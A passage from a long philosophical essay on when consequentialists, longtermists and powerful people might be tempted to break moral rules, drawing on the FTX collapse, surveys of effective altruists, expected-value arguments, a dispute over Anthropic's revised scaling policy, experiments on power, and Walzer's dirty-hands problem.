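The movement's good name may have helped FTX too. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* quotes MacAskill's response to the collapse, in which he said that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote. A group with a reputation for honesty is especially useful to a cheat, because people who trust the group may trust him without checking.

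### What the public noticed after FTX

Very few Americans could have changed their minds about effective altruism, because very few had heard of it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the movement's own survey, questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1–2% showed any real knowledge of effective altruism when they had to explain it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) found similarly low awareness, and no dramatic change since May 2022, six months before the collapse.

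More people had heard of FTX (16%) and Bankman-Fried (20%), though both figures had fallen slightly since 2024. Among those who really knew about effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower on average (about 4.4) than those who hadn't (5.6).

We would expect that gap if the fraud had harmed the movement's reputation, but it is weak evidence. One or two per cent of 5,600 is only about 56 to 112 people. People who follow financial news may also have disliked effective altruism for other reasons.

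Students also seem to have taken little notice. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports interviews on university campuses in the months after the collapse. Of 233 students who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. But the interviewers had asked what effective altruism meant and where the students had heard of it. A commenter pointed out that someone could answer both questions without revealing that the scandal had lowered their opinion of the movement.

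National surveys reveal little about the small groups whose opinions matter most to a movement like this, such as policymakers, wealthy donors and scientists. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports a claim that the scandal had "unusually spooked" people who work in policy. One of the post's writers found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. A commenter who asked about surveys of machine-learning researchers and Bay Area technology workers was told that none seemed to be planned. So the evidence of little harm comes mostly from people who had little to do with the movement.

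### What happened among members and donors

Members noticed the FTX collapse much more. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 effective altruists surveyed in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the collapse. Among them, 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with the movement publicly. While 58% had new concerns about its central organisations, only 25% had new concerns about its principles.

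Members therefore mostly doubted their institutions and kept their beliefs. The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks utilitarians do this too readily. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, he says that when utilitarian projects go wrong, insiders blame misguided practitioners or the wrong sort of utilitarianism, and never ask whether something in utilitarian thinking caused the trouble. He points out that the risk of a theory going wrong in practice is one of its consequences, so utilitarians especially should count it. He is right about that, but the risk has to be compared with the risks of other theories. As Daily Nous notes, crude versions of other moral theories have also done harm in practice, and people who gave up utilitarianism would have to believe something else.

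Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, a smaller follow-up a year later, found that satisfaction had slipped slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Of its 398 respondents, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted effective altruist projects or ideas. But only 13% of those who explained why they were dissatisfied named FTX as a very important reason. The larger survey in 2024 put average satisfaction at 7.11, close to the 2022 figure. People who left in disgust were presumably less likely to answer any of these surveys, so the true effect may be larger.

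Data on people's behaviour look worse than data on their feelings. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, gathered public data from several of the movement's organisations, including Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
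|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Rising by 289 a month | Falling by 153 a month |
| Donors to EA Funds each month | Above the year before in every month since 2017 | About 20% below the year before by September 2023 |
| Donations to EA Funds, January to September | 2022 total | 23% lower in 2023 |
| New pledges to Giving What We Can | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |

The timing suggests that FTX was at least partly responsible, but the damage to the movement's reputation can't explain all of this. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen and inflation was high, so some donors had less to give. Giving What We Can had held a pledge drive in early 2022 but not in early 2023. Some donors may have given to the same causes through another organisation, which would reduce donations to EA Funds without hurting the people those causes help. The movement also lost donations from the FTX Foundation,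 which had been expected to become one of its biggest funders. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* calls this loss by far the biggest effect on fundraising. Fundraisers for the movement said that a couple of large donors became more cautious, a few gave more to fill the gap, and most carried on as before.

The decline didn't last. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's programmes, reports in *Building sustainable momentum* that engagement with them fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, against targets of 7.5–10%. Part of the earlier fall may have been deliberate, since CEA says it chose not to prioritise growth in 2024. CEA is reporting on its own work, and its programmes can grow without outsiders trusting the movement more. Still, the figures suggest that effective altruism has so far avoided the permanent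 decline in Tirole's model.

The movement had hardly any standing with the general public, so the FTX scandal probably did little damage there. It did more damage among members and small donors, who had far less to do with the fraud than FTX's executives did.

### Should do-gooders be unusually considerate?

Five years before the collapse, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argued in *Considering Considerateness* (2017) that members of altruistic communities should behave better than ordinary morality requires. They call people considerate if their treatment of others is notably guided by how those others would like to be treated. This includes being friendly, reliable and honest.

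The direct benefits of considerate behaviour are usually small. A friendly email briefly improves one person's mood, which is trivial compared with what a good charity can do in the time it took to write. An altruist might therefore think she has more important things to do. She might also think she can do more good by being inconsiderate, for example by showing donors only the favourable evidence about her charity.

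Schubert and colleagues reply that the indirect effects are much larger, especially in a close community that does important work. A member's behaviour affects her reputation among people she will need to work with for years, how far members trust and help one another, and what outsiders think of the whole community. If the community is well known, it can also affect how people behave in society at large. Early behaviour matters most in a growing movement, because newcomers copy how existing members behave.

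They think effective altruists have another reason to be careful. They cite work by the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett as evidence that people stereotype consequentialists, and especially utilitarians, as callous rule-breakers. Outsiders would take a single scandal as confirmation of this stereotype, and might turn against the whole idea of using results to guide charity. This prediction seems to have held for newspapers after the FTX scandal, but not for members, most of whom kept their principles.

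The utilitarian stereotype seems to combine a willingness to harm one person to save several others with equal concern for strangers and friends. A person can have either trait without the other. Only the first gives a depositor reason to fear for his money. The second might worry a friend who hopes for special treatment, but it gives a stranger some reason to feel safer. A movement that wants people to trust it could therefore keep its unusual generosity and firmly reject using people as means. The rejection has to be sincere, because outsiders who read its members' arguments will find out if it isn't.

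Schubert and colleagues admit that being considerate has drawbacks. Someone who is always helpful will get more and more trivial requests. Campaigners sometimes have to annoy people to draw attention to a neglected problem. It may be right to be less friendly or helpful to a colleague who behaves badly, but not less honest, because other people will take dishonesty as a sign of how one behaves in general.

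They suspect that effective altruists should be much more intellectually honest than ordinary morality requires, and should even volunteer the main arguments against their own views. They call their analysis cursory and give no figures for any of these effects, so it doesn't establish how much time altruists should spend on good manners. For major breaches of trust, though, rough estimates are enough. In the example above, the damage to the movement outweighed the gain even at a 5% chance of exposure.

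They also say that being considerate is an investment, so it is worth less if a movement can do most of its good in the next few years. Someone who believes time is short will give considerateness less weight.

### A reason to hide wrongdoing?

Reputation depends on what people find out. If the member who was thinking of breaking a rule cares about her movement's good name, she could leave the rule alone, or she could break it and cover her tracks. Suppose that for 2 units she can cut the chance of exposure from 5% to 1%. The breach is then worth

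10 − 2 − 0.01 × 500 = +3.

The argument from reputation has taught her to spend more on secrecy.

Suppose a director discovers that a colleague has deceived donors. Admitting it now would do the movement 200 units of harm. If she says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the deception will come out anyway and do 800 units of harm, because people would also blame the movement for the cover-up. The expected harm of silence is 160 units, so silence looks better by 40. Even if the cover-up is worse than the crime, as people often say, that is a reason to be open only if the cover-up is likely enough to fail.

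After the collapse, a journalist told Bankman-Fried that he had been good at talking about ethics. He replied that he had to be, because "it's what reputations are made of, to some extent", according to Daily Nous. Whatever he meant, someone who values ethics mainly for the sake of reputation has no reason to behave well when nobody can see.

Consequentialists can answer part of this objection by also counting the harm to the people deceived. If the member's breach does them 12 units of harm, whether or not they ever find out, the secret version is worth 3 − 12 = −9. The director's silence also does harm that doesn't depend on discovery, because donors go on giving money they would have given elsewhere and the colleague remains free to deceive more of them. An argument about the movement's reputation can leave these people out completely, though they have the most to lose.

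Concealment also makes honest members harder to trust. The donor in the earlier example thinks that 30% of fundraisers are dishonest. If the movement exposes 90% of its cheats, a fundraiser with a clean record has only about a 4% chance of being dishonest. If it hides them so well that only 10% are exposed, the chance is about 28%, barely lower than the original 30%. Honest fundraisers therefore have good reason to want their movement to expose wrongdoing as a general practice.

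But the director is deciding only one case, and hiding it won't change what donors believe about the movement unless somebody finds out. Under Christiano's rule of acting as if everyone knew what kind of person one is, she would disclose it. If she judges each case separately, she will still find reasons to stay quiet. She also works for the movement, likes her colleague and wants to keep her job, so she is likely to underestimate the chance of discovery.

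Considerateness alone doesn't settle whether the director should tell the donors. They would want to know, but the colleague would very much like her to keep it to herself, and so would most of the organisation. Schubert and colleagues accept that honesty can conflict with friendliness. If the director is considerate mainly to the people she sees every day, she will wrongly protect them over the donors.

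A moral movement also needs a rule that anyone who finds good evidence of serious wrongdoing should promptly tell the people it endangers, or someone with the power to protect them, regardless of the effect on the movement's reputation. The rule still allows for privacy. Members needn't tell donors about a colleague's illness or divorce, because the donors aren't at risk and have no claim to know.

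The rule also needs to be applied by someone who won't suffer from the result. The director could agree in advance that an outside investigator will look into serious complaints and publish the findings, and that nobody will lose their job for complaining. AnonymousEAForumAccount mentions allegations that leaders of effective altruism had been warned about Bankman-Fried's behaviour. Whether or not the allegations are true, a warning that reaches only insiders doesn't help a customer decide where to keep his savings.

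Expelling wrongdoers isn't enough either. Tirole observes that a car buyer doesn't know who built his car, but the manufacturer can maintain quality by firing careless workers. A movement that anyone can join can't dismiss its members, though its organisations can refuse a person's money or decline to employ him. And if a charity dismisses a dishonest fundraiser without saying why, it protects its own reputation, but the next charity to hire him sees only a clean record.

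## Do the reasons hold when the future of civilisation seems at stake?

If breaking a rule would cause a scandal that loses a movement 500 units of good, that is a strong reason not to break it for a gain of 10 units, but hardly any reason not to break it for a gain of a billion. Lost trust, lost donors and a weakened habit of honesty are limited harms. Someone who thinks his act might save civilisation can admit all of them and still say they are too small to matter.

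Longtermists are especially likely to face this challenge. They think improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, largely because so many people may live in it. Suppose a fraud would do as much harm as 1,000 deaths but have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. That chance is worth 8,000 lives if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and about 10 million if we also count 10 trillion future people.

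### When the size of the future cancels out

A consequentialist who decides by expected value should break a rule only if

pG > qL,

where p is the chance that the breach helps, G is the good it would then do, q is the chance that it backfires, and L is the harm it would then do. The challenge assumes that G grows with the size of the future while L stays fixed.

Often L grows too. Suppose a virologist thinks that a kind of experiment has a 1% chance of starting a catastrophic pandemic in the next decade, and she tells ministers that the chance is 10%. If they believe her, they may pass safety rules that prevent the pandemic. If they find out that she exaggerated, they may ignore the next virologist who warns them, and that warning may be true. Her lie could prevent a catastrophe or help to cause one. If either would change the outcome by the same amount, V, the test is

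pV > qV, or simply p > q.

V no longer appears. The table compares a breach that is certain to kill 1,000 people with one that endangers the same people it is meant to save. p is one in a million in both cases, and q is two in a million in the second.

| People at stake | Expected gain | Loss if the cost is fixed | Expected loss if the same people are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
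| 10 trillion | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 million |

A bigger future makes breaking a moral rule look better if the harm from breaking it is fixed, but worse if breaking it endangers that same future. In the second case, anyone who appeals to the trillions of people who might live has also given a reason to fear that breaking the rule will backfire.

G and L can differ. If a backfire would destroy a tenth as much as success would save, p has to exceed only a tenth of q. But the virologist still has to know how the two chances compare, and she has no record of similar cases from which to estimate either.

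Someone planning a fraud for the sake of the future can easily miss this, because he sees only the fixed losses. He can count his customers and what he owes them, but not the warnings that officials will ignore. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related point in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He suggested thinking of a person's character as a multiplier, usually between −1 and +1, on everything else that determines their impact. If so, someone whose character stays bad does 1,000 times as much harm when he makes his projects 1,000 times larger.

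The size of the future also cancels out in a game that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Bankman-Fried in March 2022, as quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous. The game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with a small caveat, and defended playing again and again. By the inequality he was right to play, since 51 is more than 49. But Cowen had stipulated the 51%, whereas a founder has to estimate his own chances. If he estimates 51%, the true figure could easily be 49%, and by the same inequality he should then stop.

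### When only the gain grows

In other cases the challenge succeeds. Suppose a laboratory technician discovers that a dangerous virus may have escaped. She has signed an agreement not to discuss her work with outsiders, and her manager tells her to wait, but she phones the health authority anyway. If the virus has escaped, her call may prevent a pandemic. Otherwise, she may lose her job, the laboratory may lose a week's work, and an inspector will have wasted a day.

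None of those losses grows with the number of people a pandemic could kill. If her call has a 1% chance of preventing a million deaths, it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and she should make it even though she is probably mistaken. Hooker's rule about disasters would presumably permit the call too.

Her breach is also easier to correct than the virologist's. She is telling the truth to people whose job is to check it, so they can correct her mistake within days, whereas his plan works only if nobody checks. Someone who thinks that only G grows in his case should ask whether people would be less able to prevent the catastrophe if he were wrong and everybody found out. If so, L grows as well.

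### The last round

People often cooperate because they expect to deal with one another again. Suppose two laboratories share safety research, and one director thinks that each further year of this does 5 units of good. She could gain 20 units now by a betrayal that would end the arrangement. If there is always a 90% chance that it would otherwise last another year, its future is worth

5 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 units,

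so betrayal is a bad bargain. If the chance is 50%, its future is worth only 5 units, and betrayal looks better. The two are equal at 80%.

Someone who thinks the decisive moment has arrived will think they are unlikely to need other people's trust later, or that later years hardly count. Longtermists say things that could encourage this view. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* quotes a passage in which MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. In an interview for Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, Ord says that "what we do now will define the whole future". But "now" in such statements can cover decades or longer, which leaves plenty of time for the need for trust to arise.

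The director's belief can also make her lose this trust before the last round comes. If the other laboratory knows she thinks next year will decide everything, it has reason to stop sharing its most sensitive results this year. If several people each expect a final round, they may all start protecting themselves early and lose the cooperation that could have prevented the catastrophe.

Schubert and colleagues accepted that considerate behaviour is worth less when time is short, and any reason that depends on future dealings is also weaker then. Other reasons still hold. The people who are deceived still suffer, and the deceiver is no less likely to deceive herself. Trustworthiness can also matter in a single meeting, as it does in Parfit's desert example.

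A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause developing more powerful AI models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, and that falling behind would be bad for safety. It did not lower its existing safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, defending the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the policy had always allowed revisions, though he accepted that people could easily have thought it was binding. A critic who commented on his piece said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an observer who noticed that critics tended to talk about broken promises and defenders about the greater good.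 Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wanted a senseless pause just because Anthropic had promised one, but that even a justified breach doesn't excuse the company from its consequences. One likely consequence is that people will trust its next commitment less, which could affect the future the company says it wants to protect.

### "I know something they don't"

People who think the future depends on them usually also think they understand the danger better than others do. Sometimes they are right. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before most of his colleagues took atomic weapons seriously. But he could show other physicists his reasoning. In 1939 he urged them to keep their uranium results secret, and he helped write the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. He kept relying on persuasion even after a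 group in Paris refused to keep its results secret.

Many others were just as sure and were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Many educated people shared his fear of overpopulation, which helped to justify a campaign in India in which officials sterilised millions of people, often by pressuring or forcing them. Famine on the scale he predicted never came. Supporters of the coercion could have argued that preventing such a famine justified a few years of harsh measures.

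These two cases don't show how often such claims are true. As with the manager's false exceptions, we need to know how often people who made similar claims were right, and how many went on to do harm. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* says that people who did harm for "the greater good" seem to have a terrible record, and that they include many of the worst people in history. Few of them could have recognised their mistake from how certain they felt.

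Secrecy makes the claim harder to test, because if a founder can't tell anyone why civilisation needs his customers' money, nobody can point out any mistake in his reasoning. Some information is too dangerous to publish, but he can nearly always show it to a few well-informed people who would gain nothing from his plan. If he won't, he gives up the best evidence he could get that his case is like Szilard's.

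### What longtermists have said about harmful means

The best-known longtermists have rejected harmful means in print. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill says that naive calculations that seem to justify doing harm for good results are almost never correct in practice. He adds, in a line Daily Nous quotes, that it is "plausibly" wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. An act consequentialist could accept the first claim but not the second. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) highlights the book's slogan for reformers, "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour."

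In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warns that people who see others ignoring an enormous danger are tempted to think they may do anything to prevent it. He says they must never give in, because one person without integrity could discredit the whole cause. Here L grows with G, because the damage is to the work of protecting the future.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, MacAskill posted passages from both books. He wrote that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and that anyone who thought they were the exception was fooling themselves.

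An article by MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, first published by 80,000 Hours in 2017 and since revised, leaves more room for exceptions. It advises people not to take a job that directly does serious harm, even if they expect to do more good overall. It also rules out committing fraud to donate the money, hiding important negative facts to make a charity sound better, covering up for someone who does important work, and violent protest about a possible AI disaster.

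But the article also says that rights are not absolute, and that most people would agree to killing one person to save 100,000. It gives a rough impression of the philosophical literature, in which many people think serious harm becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and those with stricter views might want more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect and not the means, two to five times may be enough. Its example of a justified exception is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to protect 1,200 Jewish workers.

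Requiring the benefits to be 100 times the harms can't restrain someone who compares a fraud with the whole future. If the fraud does as much harm as 1,000 deaths and would save 8 billion people, the ratio is 8 million. The article also tells people to count hidden harms and to be highly confident that the benefits are that much larger, and these conditions matter more. Schindler could be confident because he could see whom he was protecting and what would happen to them otherwise, but a founder with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction can't be confident that he will.

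A strict maximiser of expected value would object that confidence shouldn't count separately, because the calculation already includes the probability. The best reply is that someone who sees only a tiny chance of helping usually can't tell whether that chance is larger than the chance of doing equally great harm.

MacAskill and Todd also give a reason that doesn't depend on results. In a survey they cite, only 24% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so nobody should be certain that it is true. Someone who is unsure should give some weight to the view that fraud is wrong whatever it achieves. This is sensible at ordinary stakes, but it may not help at very high ones. If a person weights each theory by its probability and by how much is at stake under it, a vast future can outweigh the wrongness of fraud even if consequentialism has only a 24% chance of being true.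 Moral uncertainty restrains that person only if they don't automatically follow the theory under which the most is at stake.

### Can a consequentialist mean it?

Critics doubted that these statements were sincere. Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* asks why effective altruists, who by MacAskill's definition act on the evidence about how to do the most good, shouldn't break a moral rule when the evidence favours breaking it. On this view, Bankman-Fried's mistake was to break the rules so ineptly that he had little left to donate. The philosopher who wrote the Daily Nous post said that anyone as clever as MacAskill could think of counterexamples to MacAskill's line about harm "in a heartbeat", and doubted that MacAskill believed it in that simple form.

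Some critics went further and said that denials from consequentialists are worthless. If a consequentialist thought that good ends justify bad means, he could treat protecting the movement as a good end and lying about his views as the means. The suspicion isn't absurd, since Sidgwick thought utilitarians should keep some of their conclusions fairly secret. But the article by MacAskill and Todd used a banker who commits fraud as an example of what isn't allowed, five years before the FTX scandal. Mill and Hare defended firm rules long before that.

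MacAskill can also reply that he isn't a strict consequentialist. He has said he rejects the utilitarian idea that the ends always justify the means, and accepts moral side-constraints. Longtermism doesn't require consequentialism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which he wrote with Hilary Greaves, distinguishes the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are from the claim that they matter most to what we ought to do. People can accept the first claim and still think they have no right to steal for the sake of the future.

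Strict consequentialists need another reply. *Naive vs prudent utilitarianism* compares them to archers on a windy day. A naive archer aims straight at the target and misses, while a better one allows for the wind, just as a prudent utilitarian allows for bias before deciding. In a discussion of *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, a critic objected that people are so bad at working out how to achieve their ends that recommending the theory could itself lead to catastrophe. The reply was that naive calculation is not part of utilitarianism as such. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the harm people do by misapplying the theory still counts among its results.

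Other critics object to the reasoning even when it gives the right answer. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* accuses longtermists of letting the number of future people outweigh present moral problems. When a fraud endangers the future it is meant to protect, the inequality implies that it is wrong, but almost entirely for the sake of people who don't exist yet, because the customers' losses hardly affect the sum. Many people will think that this gets the main reason wrong. An act consequentialist can only reply that the customers count as much as anyone else, and that there are far fewer of them than there are future people.

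An act consequentialist can sincerely adopt "the ends don't justify the means" as a decision procedure, though not as a criterion of rightness. He can say openly that a fraud that really saved civilisation would be right, but that he doesn't trust anyone, including himself, to recognise one. If he is a founder, his customers may still prefer someone who thinks fraud is wrong in itself, but they at least know what he believes.

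## Do the reasons weaken for powerful people who answer to no one?

A founder's customers can withdraw their money if they dislike what he believes about fraud, but people who live under a dictator usually have no such choice, and no court will punish the dictator. In Plato's *Republic*, a speaker named Glaucon describes someone even less accountable, a shepherd who finds the ring of Gyges, which makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would behave as badly, because people act justly only for fear of the consequences to themselves.

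The ring protects the shepherd from punishment but does not reduce the harm to the king. Suppose the murder benefits the shepherd by 10 units, harms everyone else by 50, and would normally bring a punishment that harms him by 30. For an egoist, the ring changes the total from 10 − 30 = −20 to +10, so he kills the king. An impartial consequentialist also counts the harm to others and gets 10 − 50 = −40 even with the ring.

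She still loses a safeguard, because fear of punishment also stops people who have convinced themselves that a murder would be for the best. A shepherd who sincerely thinks he would rule better than the king has only his own judgment to stop him once he has the ring.

Unlike the shepherd, who found his ring, most powerful people get their power from voters, investors or colleagues, who try to guess beforehand how they will use it. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano considers the case where nobody will ever find out. He thinks it tells us little about ordinary secrets, because the act would have to leave no trace, and other people would have to be unable to read the person's intentions or know anything about how he reasons. The ring hides what the shepherd does, but people who knew him before may have a fair idea of what he would do with it. Ambitious people therefore have a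 reason to be trustworthy while they are seeking power, but someone who already holds power for life has much less reason.

### Dealing with people who can't resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would be required, out of humanity, to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice. On his view, people follow rules of justice because they all gain by it, and we would gain nothing by following those rules with these creatures.

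Gauthier also acknowledges that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that on his theory it would then have no reason not to. His condition for constrained maximisation shows why. In the earlier example, each person got 1/3 without cooperation and 2/3 with it, and cooperators had to recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fooled them. For someone strong enough to get 0.6 without cooperation, that ratio must be above 15.

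A consequentialist counts the weak creatures' welfare as much as anyone's, so she needn't follow Hume or Gauthier. If they plant nothing because she promised them food for the winter, breaking the promise will starve them whether or not they can resent it. But power weakens one of her reasons to keep her word. A manager who deceives her lenders may lose loans she needs for later projects, while a ruler who can tax people needs their trust less.

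A powerful person should be slow to conclude that she answers to no one. Hume himself says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted the Europeans to imagine they were in this position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

### Advisers who are afraid to object

Powerful people ought to be better than most at judging results. A president can consult intelligence agencies and nearly any expert in the country. But many of those experts depend on the president for their jobs.

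Suppose five advisers each have a 60% chance of spotting that a plan is a mistake. If everyone who spots it speaks up, the chance that nobody objects is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If only one in ten of them dares to speak, each adviser has a 6% chance of objecting, and the chance that nobody does is

0.94⁵ ≈ 73%.

Suppose a ruler thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being a mistake, and his advisers raise no objections. If he takes into account that they may be afraid to object, he should still put the chance at about 42%. If he wrongly thinks they are fearless, he will put it at 1%.

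During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests because they were afraid to admit they had missed their targets. The government took grain based on these figures, and many millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him, which taught other officials to keep quiet.

Mao's mistakes killed far more people than a village headman's could have, but power also makes good decisions matter more. The larger stakes alone are therefore not a reason against making exceptions to moral rules. Powerful people have more reason to avoid exceptions when power makes them wrong more often or lets their mistakes continue for longer.

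| Reason to follow rules | How power can weaken it | How power can strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fallibility | Better information and expert staff | Flattery and less correction |
| Self-deception | Less need for money or approval | More tempting exceptions, and nobody to object |
| Cooperation | Force or wealth can replace consent | Large projects need many people to report honestly |
| Reputation | Exposure costs the wrongdoer less | A scandal discredits a whole institution |

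The reasons based on cooperation and reputation probably weaken on balance, at least for a ruler secure enough to ignore what people think. Experiments can help show how power affects judgment and self-restraint.

### Experiments on power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) appointed 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders with real power over their followers' money. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to pay one or three followers in the same room. With one follower, a leader could keep the default payments, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders could also take 150 points at a cost of 180. The table gives the predicted chance that a leader took extra money at the followers' expense.

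| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power wasn't the only thing that varied between these groups. The fourth option tripled what a leader could take, so it also increased the temptation. The smaller theft still took 60 points in total, so three followers lost only 20 each, which may have seemed less cruel than taking 60 from one person.

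In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. When asked beforehand what a responsible leader should do, only about 3% of participants chose the selfish option. The researchers then gave 72 of the leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and the fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at first, but the study found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Most of the change came after the larger prize appeared, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of power from that of temptation.

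Power may also make people trust their own judgment too much. *Power and overconfident decision making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments in which power led to overconfident decisions that lost people money. A university press release, *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), describes one in which people wrote about a time when they had or lacked power over others, then bet on their answers to six factual questions. Only those who had recalled having power lost money. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when researchers gave people in powerful roles fake test results showing that they had little aptitude for leadership.

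*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found some evidence that power leads people to overrate their understanding. In the first study, 163 people, nearly all students, imagined either choosing a flatmate or urgently needing a room. Some then rated how well they understood everyday procedures, such as cooking pasta, and explained them in writing. On a seven-point scale, people in the powerful role rated themselves about half a point higher than judges did, while the others' ratings almost matched the judges'. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Across all three studies, with 607 people, power had little effect on a related illusion, the belief that one can explain how devices like zips work.

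*Power Increases Hypocrisy*, a well-known paper by Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), reported that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but cheated more themselves. Diederik Stapel later admitted fabricating data in other work, and journals retracted more than 50 of his papers. This one doesn't seem to be among them, but it would be unwise to rely on it until an independent team has repeated its five studies.

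Independent replications of other work on power haven't always succeeded. In a 2006 experiment, people who had remembered having power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads that looked correct to themselves but backwards to an onlooker. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the experiment in person and online, with mixed results. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect.

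Remembering having power for a few minutes is also very different from holding it for ten years among flatterers, and these experiments gave nobody the chance to break a norm for a good cause. They do suggest that many people behave worse when they have more power over others. The evidence that power makes people overconfident is weaker. None of these findings suggest that powerful people are especially good at recognising exceptions to moral rules.

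### Officials who know only averages

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin gives a reason for officials to follow rules even if they are unbiased. Private people often know a lot about their own circumstances and those of people close to them, while officials mostly know averages and totals. Officials can therefore predict what a policy will usually do to most people, but not what it will do to each person. Goodin concludes that they know enough to choose general rules by their results, but not enough to calculate the results case by case.

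Suppose a ministry knows that 800 of 1,000 older miners have damaged lungs, but not which ones. An early pension does 5 units of good if the miner is ill and wastes 2 units if he is well. Paying all of them produces

800 × 5 − 200 × 2 = 3,600.

If officials judge each miner individually and are right 80% of the time, they will pay 640 ill miners and 40 healthy ones, for a total of 640 × 5 − 40 × 2 = 3,120. Individual judgment beats the rule only if officials are right more than about 91% of the time.

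Goodin's argument works best for decisions about many similar people. It has less force for a head of government in a single crisis, who may know more about the case than anyone else. It also weakens as governments collect more data on individuals. If a medical test could identify the ill miners 95% of the time, the ministry should use it, though it would still be following a rule: pay those who fail the test.

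### Dirty hands

Another tradition holds that nobody can govern well while keeping every moral rule. Michael Walzer named his paper "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an election only by promising a corrupt local boss contracts to build schools. In another, a new leader must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs.

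Walzer thinks that the leader should sometimes give the order, but that he still does wrong by giving it, and that a good leader will know this and feel guilty. An act consequentialist denies that the order was wrong if it really had the best results. He can still want leaders to feel guilty, just as Hare wanted the man at the Berlin border to feel guilty, because a leader who feels no guilt will find it too easy to give the next order.

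This isn't a licence for rulers who answer to nobody. Walzer admires the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill an official and accept execution for it, and he would like politicians to be punished in some way too. But he notes that rulers who break moral rules for reasons of state usually go unpunished, while the state does punish people who break its laws for moral reasons.

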